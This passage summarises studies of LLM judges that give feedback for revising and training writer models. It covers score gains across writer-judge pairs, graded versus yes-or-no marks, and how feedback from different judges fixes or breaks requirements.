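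Scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight combinations of writer, judge and subject. Qwen3-30B's feedback led to larger gains than GPT-OSS-20B's in all four matched comparisons. The scorer belonged to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so a preference for its own family probably doesn't explain this difference. But Zhang and colleagues did not test an instruction to revise without feedback, so part of each gain may come from the second attempt. The judges were also larger than the writers, and their feedback may have drawn on information the writers lacked, an advantage that self-refinement doesn't have.

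The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters, but the researchers did not measure the accuracy of both judges, so it is unclear whether the more accurate one gave more useful feedback. They studied that question in training instead. When GPT-OSS-20B gave marks from 0 to 10 instead of yes-or-no verdicts, it agreed less with the reference labels in all four settings. The models trained on these marks still scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, though some differences were very small. The finer marks may have helped by separating answers that yes-or-no verdicts had treated as equal.

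Revision may depend on accuracy in a different way, since a writer acts on individual complaints. Kumar and colleagues found that the number of requirements a revision fixed varied little with the source of the feedback, but the number it broke varied greatly. A judge that wrongly flags good passages can do more damage than one that misses a few faults. Kumar and colleagues also repeated their experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. When Haiku was given the request or source, its feedback raised the results on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, whereas Gemini's had clearly helped only on the first.
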